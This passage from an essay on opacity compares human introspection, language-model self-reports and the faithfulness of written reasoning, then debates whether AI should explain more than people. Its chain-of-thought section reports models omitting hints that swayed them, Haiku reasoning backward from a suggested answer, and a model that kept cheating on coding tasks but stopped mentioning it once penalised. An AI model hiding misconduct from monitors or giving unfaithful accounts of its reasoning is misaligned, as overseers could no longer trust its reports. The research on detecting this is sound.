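where each a is the home's score for one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that she puts on it. She then takes the home with the higher value. Suppose she puts 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. She chooses A.

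Home A leads by 0.4 on size and trails by 0.7 on the kitchen, so from this one choice an observer learns only that size counts more than 1.75 times as much as the kitchen for her. Choices between other homes narrow the range, but the researchers found in simulations that they needed many such choices to measure one person's weights.

People do not always weigh every attribute. Some choose on a single attribute, and others pick the home that is better on more of the attributes they care about. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that weighing every attribute best described only 40% of the participants. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, which probably made people look less aware of their own choices than they were.

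The researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Correlation doesn't measure whether the sizes match, since someone who reported every weight at half its fitted value would still score 1, but the sizes were close as well. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reported weights were off by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 in the two studies of homes and 0.21 for films.

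About half of the participants choosing homes had an easy task because they relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Without these participants, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which shortcuts they had used, which is better than the one in six expected from guessing.

The last two studies tested for privileged access. Each new participant saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made and tried to estimate that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. These observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, even without a bonus. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They must have known something that their choices did not reveal to the observers.

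This may have been memory rather than introspection. A woman who hates small rooms may remember this about herself and so report that she gave size a lot of weight. Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out that such memories explain the whole difference, but they doubt it because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists who did not know the outcome, and the scientists' average forecast was a correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average forecast of 0.32.

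### What a table of nine attributes leaves out

Morris and colleagues studied repeated choices that depended on participants' tastes. They showed every attribute in a table and told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, warn that long series of choices tire people and push them towards deciding by a single attribute, which they might not do in ordinary life. Their method needs only 14 choices, each among three homes. They found that people who knew better how much weight they gave each attribute were happier with their choices.

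Morris and colleagues say their results might not carry over to decisions about other people. Someone making such a decision may not want to know that a social bias influenced it, or may know and keep quiet. The experiment also asked only about attributes in the table. Someone could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still tended to pick whichever home appeared on the right. The researchers shuffled the positions, so this habit would have shown up only as noise.

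The new results do not contradict the stocking experiment, because the people looking at stockings had to judge the effect of something they had never thought of as a consideration, whereas the renters were judging considerations they were reading about at the time. A loan officer might therefore say quite accurately how she weighed income against missed payments, yet have no idea that the applicant's surname had affected her.

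People's accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well people understood themselves did not predict who would be accurate, so a bank could not use them to find the officers who explain their decisions most accurately.

### The same test for language models

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this test to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two language models OpenAI released in 2024. The team included Adam Morris, who led the research on homes and films.

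The researchers first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They made up 100 decision tasks and assigned each to a character, so that Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat and Thor a refrigerator. For each task they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, which made Macbeth as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Then they trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

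Next, the researchers had the models make new choices and estimated the models' weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, so the model could not infer the weights from its choices.

The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense about flats and refrigerators does not explain the result, because the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for versions of the models without the special training. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring the correlations for GPT-4o shows that a straight-line relationship with the actual weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in its reported weights before this training and 55% afterward.

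The practice also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not given the models. They made up 100 new characters and let each model choose for them according to its existing preferences. After practice, GPT-4o's reports about these choices improved from 0.46 to 0.71.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the figure of about 0.80 for people, but the two sets of figures were calculated differently. The 0.80 is the mean of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures come from pooling the attributes from all the tasks. Morris and colleagues also reported pooled figures for people, from a closely related calculation, and these are lower than 0.80.

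| Who reported | Which choices | Match between reported and actual weights, all attributes together |
|---|---|---|
| People | Homes, in two studies | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| People | Films | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Preferences from special training | 0.54, then 0.74 after practice |
| GPT-4o mini | Preferences from special training | 0.50, then 0.75 after practice |
| GPT-4o | Preferences it already had | 0.46, then 0.71 after practice |
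| GPT-4o mini | Preferences it already had | 0.40, then 0.70 after practice |

On this rough comparison, the models that had practised did about as well as people. But the people had not practised with correct answers, and might also have improved if they had. The models were also answering as characters, and accurately describing how "Macbeth" chooses a flat may not mean that a model can accurately explain why it turned down a loan applicant.

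### Accurate reports without introspection

Nobody had told the models what weights they were using, so they may have reported them by introspection. A simpler possibility is that training on Macbeth's choices left a stored association between Macbeth and low ceilings, which affects the model's output both when it chooses for him and when it describes his tastes. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test which explanation is right.

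In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this study had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but argue that accurate reports are not enough to establish introspection. They set two conditions. The model must have privileged access, which for a language model means that its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the prompt alone. It must also represent those states and base its report on that representation.

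They illustrate the second condition with an imaginary rule about a network's *activations*, the numbers its units pass on while it processes a text. A programmer could write the rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever these numbers get unusually large. The message could be highly reliable, and it would use information that is not in the prompt. But the rule would react to a quantity, as a smoke alarm does, without representing anything about the network's state.

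Some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In one, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models read short descriptions of actions, some kind and some cruel. The researchers sorted the descriptions into two groups according to each model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it label new ones. The model did well, but it could have done so without consulting its internal states, because the groups largely matched the difference between right and wrong actions, which it could pick up from the descriptions.

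Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before using the activations to form the groups. The new groups still depended on the activations but were no longer related to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the words, before the network had processed them, predicted the groups at least as well as the model did.

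Another experiment does meet the first condition. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when he had added a concept directly to their activations, with no sign of the change in the prompt. Singh and colleagues asked whether such models detect the change itself or only that something is unusual. They ran the test on models that anyone can download and added a version in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject but left its activations alone.

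Two models that had done well on the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported the strange prompt as an injected thought. The researchers then let them choose between "altered prompt", "altered activations" and "neither". Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen tended to answer "neither" whatever had happened. This is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they think training could probably teach models to tell an altered prompt from altered activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but this doesn't show that models can't introspect.

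The evidence about people would not clearly pass the stricter test either. The renters knew more about their own weights than their observers did, but they could have done so by remembering their own tastes well, without monitoring the decision.

How an explanation is produced affects when it will be wrong. Suppose a decision-maker explains why an application was refused by drawing on general knowledge of how such decisions are usually made. The explanation will be right if the decision was made for ordinary reasons, but wrong if the cause was unusual, such as a prejudice or a shortcut that nobody suspected. Those unusual cases are the ones where an examiner most needs an accurate explanation.

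### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, looks like a record of the decision as it happens. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Plunkett and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness usually check whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, whereas their own test checks whether it can describe one on request. The difference also matters for people. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" almost never mentioned it unprompted, but when asked, many accepted that it might have affected them.

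In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

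The tracing method that revealed how Haiku adds also revealed a case in which its written steps reversed the order of its computation. Lindsey and his colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate a cosine like that directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 was 4. The trace showed that it had worked back from the suggested 4 to a cosine that would fit.

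Written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated earlier experiments in which models had left a behaviour out of their written reasoning, but made the behaviour harder. The models then had to work through the steps in writing, where a monitor could see them. If a bank's model has to reconcile two years of an applicant's accounts, it will probably write down intermediate totals that an examiner can check. But a bias against the applicant's neighbourhood takes no working out, so it may never appear in the text.

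Developers could try to make a model's written reasoning more honest by penalising the model whenever that reasoning reveals misconduct. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider this unsafe because it could teach the model to hide the misconduct. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025, when a model trained this way kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped writing about it. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that practice at describing internal processes might improve written reasoning without this risk, though they have not tried it.

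An examiner can test what a person or a model says about a decision. If a loan officer and a language model both say that the applicant's neighbourhood played no part, she can give each pairs of files that differ only in the address. The test is easier to run on the model, because the officer would probably recognise a repeated file and try to be consistent.

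## Do people, calculators and networks share one property?

A person, an adding machine and a language model can all turn 36 + 59 into 95. An observer who sees only the answer can't tell how any of them reached it, so in that sense all three are black boxes to her. The table applies the five questions about opacity to each of them.

| Question | A person | An adding machine | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
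| Which facts are unknown? | Which steps she took, and how her brain carried them out | How the wheels and pins move | Whatever the trace of its internals missed, and how training produced the routes it uses |
| To whom? | Other people and, in part, herself | Users who have not opened it or read about it | Everyone, including the engineers who trained it |
| At what level of description? | Her method, and the brain activity behind it | The mechanism | The procedure that the weights carry out |
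| For what reason? | Nobody can record a whole working brain, and she can't observe all her own thinking | Lack of interest or training | Complexity; for outsiders, also secrecy about the weights |
| What would remove the ignorance? | For the method, questions and tests; for the rest, much better brain science | A manual or a screwdriver | More research on the network |

### Plans, copies and guesses

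Only the adding machine has a specification that an inspector can use to check each step. She can use arithmetic to see that a person or a network that answers 85 to 36 + 59 is wrong, but nobody specified the steps either should follow, so she has nothing to compare their steps with. Schooling comes closest to providing a specification for a person, since a teacher who taught carrying can check a pupil's written work. But when working mentally, the pupil may instead add 36 and 60 and take away 1.

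A network is much easier to experiment on than a person. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, gives several reasons in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of inputs, read the strength of every connection, and switch units off, and the network stays the same between experiments. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's cells, and those cells change over time. The main visual area of the human brain has about 150 million cells. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have only about 1,000 distinct units because the network reuses the same weights across the whole picture, so researchers can study every one. Researchers in different places can also examine the same unit, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain cell.

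Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku 10,000 sums. A person answering one every five seconds would need almost fourteen hours to finish them. By then she would be tired, and perhaps better at adding, so the experimenter would no longer be testing her in quite the same state. But only someone who has a network's weights can open it up this way. A customer who can only type questions to it is in much the same position as someone questioning a stranger.

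People can observe little of what happens in one another's brains, so they rely on what they know about people in general. If a colleague answers 85, most adults will guess that she forgot to carry the 1, because they have made that mistake themselves. Such guesses can be wrong about people, as the stocking experiment showed, and they are even less reliable for networks. Goodfire suspects that readers don't work out months the way Llama does. Many people also turn months into numbers, but Llama adds those numbers in an unfamiliar way.

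Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by a kind of rotation, called the "Clock" algorithm. In a simplified version, the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart on a clock face. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, we add the angles for 6 and 9, which are 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. Height on the staircase can distinguish 95 from 5 or 15. People don't learn to add this way at school, so a network's opacity is less familiar to them than a colleague's.

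### One kind of ignorance with many causes

Despite these differences, the three cases may still share one property. Schliesser doesn't think opacity is unique to AI. He writes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense, and that people are partly opaque to themselves. Whether the process is computational, social or natural, someone who has to act on its result can't follow its steps in time.

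Her ignorance has a different cause in each case, but that doesn't make it a different relation. A woman may owe money because she borrowed it, broke a neighbour's window or was fined by a court. She might have to deal with each debt differently, but she owes money in the same sense in all three cases.

Schliesser applies the idea to bureaucracies, starting from an essay that Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755. An estate owner can see what is happening on the estate, but a nation's ruler can't watch the whole population. Suppose a king wants to know how much grain his provinces have harvested. He appoints officials to find out, but he can't watch all of them either, so he can't be sure their reports are true. Schliesser calls the king's ignorance about the harvest first-order opacity and his ignorance about the officials second-order opacity. If the king appoints inspectors to watch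 the officials, he creates a third order. Schliesser argues that governments built much of their machinery, including records and statistics, to manage opacity. Companies have the same problem, and checking a mass-produced item may cost them as much as making it.

Expert advice is another example. Schliesser's *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* argues that specialisation produces more science but makes the sciences opaque to one another. A government deciding whether to build a flood barrier may need a climate scientist, an engineer and an economist, none of whom can check the other two. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) describes Elijah Millgram's bleaker view that nobody can assess an argument that runs through many fields, and that mistakes are therefore almost certain to build up.

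Kenny Easwaran commented on Schliesser's blog that relying on a language model involves much the same opacity as relying on human experts, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, objected that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but no auditor could trace how a language model produced its output. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out better auditing in future.

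The objection overstates how open bureaucracies are and how closed language models are. An auditor can find out from the files which official approved a payment, but if she asks him why, she gets his own account of his reasons. If she has a language model's weights and a full log of its inputs and random settings, she can rerun its decision and change one detail at a time, which she can't do with the official. But she can understand the bureaucracy's files because people divided its work into steps, named them and wrote rules for them. The language model's records are complete, but nobody has labelled the steps.

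Schliesser is right that the same relation holds in all these cases, but little follows from that alone. If an examiner knows only that a bank's decisions are opaque to her, she doesn't know which facts she is missing, whether she could get them, or whether she can rely on the decisions without them.

### One word for several complaints

Other writers seem to contradict each other about whether neural networks are black boxes. They can both be right, because engineers know how to train and run a network but mostly don't know what strategies it has learned. A blog post from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that "we know exactly how" deep learning works and that it is "not a black box". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers say that they don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

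Müller can likewise compare networks to the behaviourists' picture of the mind and still hold that standard opacity is specific to machine learning, if what happens between input and output is hidden in both but analysts struggle to understand networks for reasons specific to networks. People also call other machine-learning systems black boxes. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) includes random forests, which are large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. A doctor could read any one of the trees, so the main obstacle to understanding a forest is the number of trees.

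*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* lists several more distinctions that are related but not equivalent. One, from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, separates two ways an explanation can fail. Suppose a tool reports that an applicant would have got her loan if she had earned £1,000 more. The report may be wrong about the network, which might have refused her anyway. Or it may be right about the network but misleading about borrowers, because people who earn an extra £1,000 are no more likely to repay.

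"Opaque" probably has one meaning, but like "far", it tells us little without further detail. For "far", we need to know from where, and for "opaque", we need to know who is missing which facts. A person and a network can both be opaque even though different people are missing different facts about them. If so, the one-property view is right that the relation is the same, and the several-properties view is right that calling something opaque can mean many things when those details are left out. It is still disputed whether the same kind of evidence could justify relying on a person, a calculator and a network.

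### Why a network is unlike an instrument or an expert

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that "black box" could not name one property shared by people, calculators and neural networks. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but thinks the usual justifications for relying on something don't fit these networks.

The simplest justification is a good track record. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a network have failed, and those failures would not count against a network that works. Scientists therefore test each network on examples they kept out of its training. Duede thinks these tests are not enough by themselves. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the tests but behave very differently in use.

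Suppose a bank trains two networks on the same past loans. One relies on income and the other on postcode. As long as richer people live in certain postcodes, the two get equally good results. Then a developer builds expensive flats in a poor district, and the second network starts refusing people who would have repaid. The bank's engineers could have discarded the second network if they had known what each one relied on, but networks are often too opaque for them to find out.

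Scientists may need a different reason to trust a network than they have for trusting some instruments. Duede says that some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, an electric field drives the electron into other atoms, and the resulting avalanche of electrons produces a charge that the device can detect. People can rely on such a process before they understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could explain how lenses magnified things. A network runs on a computer, but the computer's physics isn't what makes the network's answers right, since someone with enough time could work out the same answers with a pencil.

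Other instruments are reliable because of a theory. A computer can simulate a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, by following steps that mathematicians can justify and that work under known conditions. Similarly, the column rule and the laws of arithmetic explain why the adding machine gives 95. Scientists know every multiplication a network performs, but they don't know which principles it applies or when those principles hold, so they can't trust it for the same reason.

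We also trust experts whose reasoning we can't follow. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and others have reviewed the proof. Duede agrees with the philosopher John Hardwig that such a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, in this case the mathematicians who can read the proof. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them directly. Explanation tools estimate how the output would change with a different input, and researchers have to infer from this what the network was responding to. Mathematicians can check a colleague's proof without studying her in this way.

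Duede concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification. He thinks it may come from experiments on the networks themselves.

### Are the categories so separate?

Duede's contrast with physical instruments may be only a matter of degree. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids for centuries without modern chemistry. The test relied on a real chemical process, but their only reasons to trust it were past success and a belief that nature is regular. They couldn't have known in advance which liquids would give a misleading result.

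Andrews (2025) objects more generally to the idea that machine learning differs from other scientific tools because it can draw conclusions without theory. Any machine learning method needs concepts or theory to get started. For example, someone at a bank has to decide what counts as a default and which facts about borrowers to record. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Duede, because the bank's staff can have good reasons for their choice of data and still not know what rule the network learned from it.

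Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, challenges the contrast between AI and human experts. She describes an expert's reasoning as a genuine black box to most people. Patients trust doctors without understanding them because institutions train, test and license doctors. She thinks institutions could check AI systems too. She would allow opaque AI in high-stakes uses only if, among other conditions, no transparent system could do the job and nobody could explain the opaque one in the time available. She says many current uses would fail her conditions.

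Ross writes about the patient's position, whereas Duede asks what the licensing body knows. Examiners can ask a medical candidate why she made a diagnosis and judge her answer. If a network outputs only a diagnosis, its examiners would have to rely on tests and on explanation tools that they would also need to check.

The evidence about self-reports doesn't help Ross, because a doctor's colleagues can judge her diagnosis without knowing what led her to it. Her stated reasons may not be what led her there, but her colleagues can still check whether a shadow on a scan supports the diagnosis, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

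The same is true of a language model that points to the shadow or writes out the proof. Duede's argument is mainly about networks that output only a prediction or a classification, and it is weaker against models that give arguments for their answers, at least when someone can check them. He himself says that opacity doesn't matter when scientists can verify an output independently, as anyone can with 36 + 59 = 95.

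### Is testing enough?

Someone could also answer Duede by testing a network so thoroughly that its workings no longer matter. This works for some tasks. If an engineer asks a network for all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it answers every one correctly, she can rely on it for 36 + 59 without knowing how it adds. She only needs to keep the weights and the wording of the question the same, and turn off any randomness in how the network picks its answer.

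For larger tasks she has to take a sample. If the network's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n randomly chosen cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a mistake, she can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would apply equally well to a person or an adding machine. But it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tests. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that networks are often impressively accurate under training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in the real world.

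Duede adds that in many fields, unusual cases are common when taken together. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of odd loan application, and each kind makes up one application in 100,000, so together they make up 5% of applications. A test on 10,000 applications would include about 500 odd ones, but about nine-tenths of the kinds would not appear at all. The engineer's estimate of the overall error rate would still be sound, because the 500 odd cases in the test represent the rest. But she would not know which kinds of application the network gets wrong, and some mistakes may be much more expensive than others.

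Even philosophers who deny that people need to see inside an algorithm want more than a track record. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends "computational reliabilism", roughly the view that people can justifiably believe an algorithm's results if it tends to give correct ones. It bases judgments of reliability on several signs. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the past performance of people working with AI as one such sign. They point out that performance can only be measured once the right answers are available, and that a good average can hide bad results for one group of people.

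*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes four tiers of behavioural tests for language models when the right answer never becomes available. The tests sort a model's recommendations by how widely they hold up. A recommendation may fail even in the user's own situation, hold only in some more specific versions of it, hold throughout it, or hold beyond it as well. If a model advises someone to accept a job, for example, they could add details about their circumstances and see whether the advice changes. This would expose arbitrary advice, but not a mistake the model makes consistently, such as always answering 85 to 36 + 59 instead of 95.

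An independent method can catch some stable mistakes. Astronomers can't visit a black hole to check their picture of it, and their telescope data are so sparse that many different images would fit. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can still establish that an opaque network is reliable if other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to make the network explainable.

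Banks have more trouble finding an independent check. If a network wrongly rejects an applicant, she never gets the chance to repay, so the mistake doesn't appear in the bank's records. The bank could find such mistakes by lending to a random sample of the applicants its network rejects, but that would cost money.

A track record also gives little reason to expect the same performance when conditions change. The column rule does give a reason to expect it of the adding machine, and general knowledge of people gives a weaker reason to expect it of a person. A loan officer who hears that the town's main factory has closed will probably realise that last year's wages are now a poor guide. A network trained on older loans may have no input that reflects the closure, and its engineers may not be able to tell how its estimates will go wrong, though experiments on its internals could eventually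 help them.

### An argument that changes its meaning

Since "opaque" leaves so much unstated, an argument can go wrong by filling in the gaps differently from one premise to the next. Here is an example:

1. People can reasonably rely on an opaque decision-maker with a good record, as patients do with doctors.
2. This diagnostic network is an opaque decision-maker with a good record.
3. Therefore people can reasonably rely on this network.

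The argument looks valid, but the doctor in premise 1 has reasons that other doctors can examine, even though the patient can't follow them. If "opaque" means that a layperson can't follow the reasons but specialists can examine them, premise 2 is false, because no specialist can examine the network's reasons. If "opaque" means that nobody can follow the reasons, premise 2 is true, but the doctor example no longer supports premise 1.

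If "opaque" means anything the patient can't follow, whether or not anyone else can, both the doctor and the network are opaque. But premise 1 would then cover far more than doctors, including the sealed device that squared 1 through 4 correctly but got 5 wrong. Patients' trust in doctors, whose colleagues can check them, doesn't support so broad a claim.

More precise terms can shift in meaning in the same way. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* calls a system opaque in principle when no user or developer can understand it, but one reason it gives is that people may not *yet* know the mathematics or natural laws behind the system. So "in principle", like "essentially opaque", can mean "for now", and a reader who takes it to mean "for ever" will wrongly conclude that research is pointless.

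To repair the argument about the network, its defender would have to identify something that does for the network what colleagues do for the doctor. She might point to large tests on patients like those the hospital treats, or to a second method that reaches the same diagnoses independently. If that evidence is good enough, she can argue for relying on the network without calling the doctor opaque.

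## Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Philosophers also compare people with AI systems to decide what regulators should demand of each. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that judges and other officials don't meet such a standard either. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the *equal opacity argument*: people are as opaque as AI systems, so AI systems should not have to explain more than people do.

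### The argument in steps

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People explain their decisions by giving reasons. They can't describe the mental processes behind the decisions, and they are often mistaken about them.
2. Reasons of this kind are good enough for most purposes, including official ones.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind, about as accurately.
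4. How much a decision-maker has to explain should depend on what is at stake, not on whether it is a person or a machine.
5. Therefore, when the stakes are the same, AI systems should not have to explain more than people do.

The claim that ordinary reasons are good enough draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. We can describe the matter it consists of, the way its parts work together, or its beliefs and desires. Dennett called these the physical, design and intentional *stances*. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. That reason is enough for her friends, and a description of her neurons would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues think that a judge's reasons work the same way, and that people need the same kind of explanation from an algorithm. For example, a driver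 doesn't need to hear about a neural network's hidden layers if her insurer can tell her that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

Zerilli and colleagues want people to have a right to an explanation, but they object to rules that treat a system's inner workings as the ideal thing to explain, especially if those rules lead courts and hospitals to choose a simpler program that makes worse decisions.

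Peters summarises a related argument by Cameron Buckner about how scientists compare machines with people. The tools that explain a network's outputs have to infer what the network responded to. Buckner takes the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended a face they had not chosen, as evidence that people have to infer their own reasons too. He concludes that an unbiased assessment would rate people and deep networks as similarly transparent.

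Probably neither version establishes *equal* opacity. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues move from saying that people are often mistaken about their motives to denying that human decisions are any more transparent than those of machines. The gap between those claims looks wider in light of later experiments on choosing homes, in which people described their own weightings fairly well. Peters also knew of no study that had tested which kind of explanation better predicts future decisions. But the argument about regulation would still work without equal opacity if people's reasons were often unreliable, we accepted them anyway, and machines could do about as well.

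One algorithm can decide about millions of people, and some critics see this as a reason to ask more of it. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that a wider reach only means higher stakes. But if higher stakes call for more explanation, a bank's network that handles every application should have to explain more than any one of the bank's loan officers, even under a rule that treats people and machines alike. The network's mistakes are also harder to escape. An applicant whom one officer misjudges can try another branch, but if the network misjudges her, every branch that uses it will refuse her.

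### When a machine malfunctions

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for certain situations, such as malfunctions caused by a technical detail. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty motorway. "It detected an obstacle" is the kind of reason a human driver might give, and it may be accurate, but it won't help the manufacturer prevent the next accident. Investigators need to find out, for example, that low sun dazzled one camera and that the software relied too heavily on it. In Dennett's terms, they need an explanation from the design stance.

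The Horizon accounting system is a real example. Its total for the Dalmellington branch was a clear reason to expect that much cash there, but the total was wrong, and nobody could have corrected it without finding out how the software had recorded one delivery four times.

A defender of equal treatment can answer that investigators do the same with people. If a bus driver blacks out at the wheel, doctors look for a medical cause, not an account of his beliefs and desires. Investigators could therefore follow the same rule for people and machines, and explain a failure at the level where it happened. This is a good answer, but investigating the car is more useful. The doctors learn about one driver, whereas a flaw in the car's software is present in every copy, and the manufacturer can repair them all. It therefore makes sense to require more thorough records from the car than from the driver.

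This does not support the House of Lords committee's demand, because a manufacturer can keep technical records for investigators without having to explain every routine decision in technical terms to the person affected.

### What may be inspected

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible reason for a double standard but don't develop it. People have a right to privacy, which protects them from some kinds of scrutiny. If a scanner could show whether a loan officer disliked an applicant's accent, the scan might be useful to the applicant, but the officer could reasonably refuse to let the bank search her brain. An engineer who examines a network's hidden units invades nobody's privacy, unless the network has memorised facts about people in its training data. So it could be fair to ask less of the officer even if she were as opaque as the network.

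Zerilli and colleagues accepted that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They saw no similar case for stricter rules about explanation, because nobody they knew of had argued that algorithms could be *more* transparent than people. Chris Olah has since come close to arguing this by pointing out that networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. If it is fair to hold machines to a higher standard where they can meet one, explanation seems to be such a case.

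The case for asking more of a network than of a person is strongest for checks that are easy to run and that answer a question someone has, such as whether an address changed the result. The fact that a test is possible isn't enough reason to require it.

### Who checks the reasons?

Jocelyn Maclure objects that people rarely make important decisions alone. In Peters' summary, Maclure holds that institutions such as courts may neutralise the limitations of individual minds, and that algorithms operate without these checks. A judge gives reasons in public, a higher court can overrule her, and a colleague on a committee can point out something she has missed. Maclure can make this objection and still accept that each person is opaque.

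Zerilli and colleagues had already argued that such checks are weaker than they look. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible, and a losing party often needs permission to appeal. Publicity about a case seems to affect judges and juries in similar ways. Groups also accept poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if she said "because I have to make copies", although everyone there had to make copies.

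That experiment concerned a small favour among strangers, so we can infer little from it about how courts treat arguments. A better reply to Maclure is that institutions can check machines too. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends using at least some lower-risk medical AI that nobody can explain, provided it passes rigorous performance tests. It also gives administrative bodies a part in evaluating such systems.

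Whether this reply works depends on what the institution has to examine. An appeal judge usually asks whether the stated reasons support the ruling. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of a decision a *normative reason*, whether or not anyone acted on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the decision-maker acted on. The appeal judge can assess the normative reasons in a ruling without knowing what the trial judge was thinking. But if a network outputs only a 0.83 chance of default, she has no reasons to assess and can only examine its track record.

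Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that algorithms should be able to help people understand why their decisions are *correct*. They think this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision better than transparency does. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because the repayments would exceed half of her income. She can check this against her payslips, and a reviewer can ask whether half is a sensible limit, even if neither knows whether a person or a program gave the reason.

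A decision can be supported by good normative reasons and still have a bad motive. Suppose a loan officer enforces the limit strictly for applicants with foreign surnames and overlooks it for everyone else. Each refusal is correct under the bank's policy, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. She would have to compare many decisions to discover the prejudice, whether they were made by an officer or a network. Maclure's objection is convincing against systems that give no checkable reasons, but reasons alone are not enough to detect this kind of prejudice in either people or machines.

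### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

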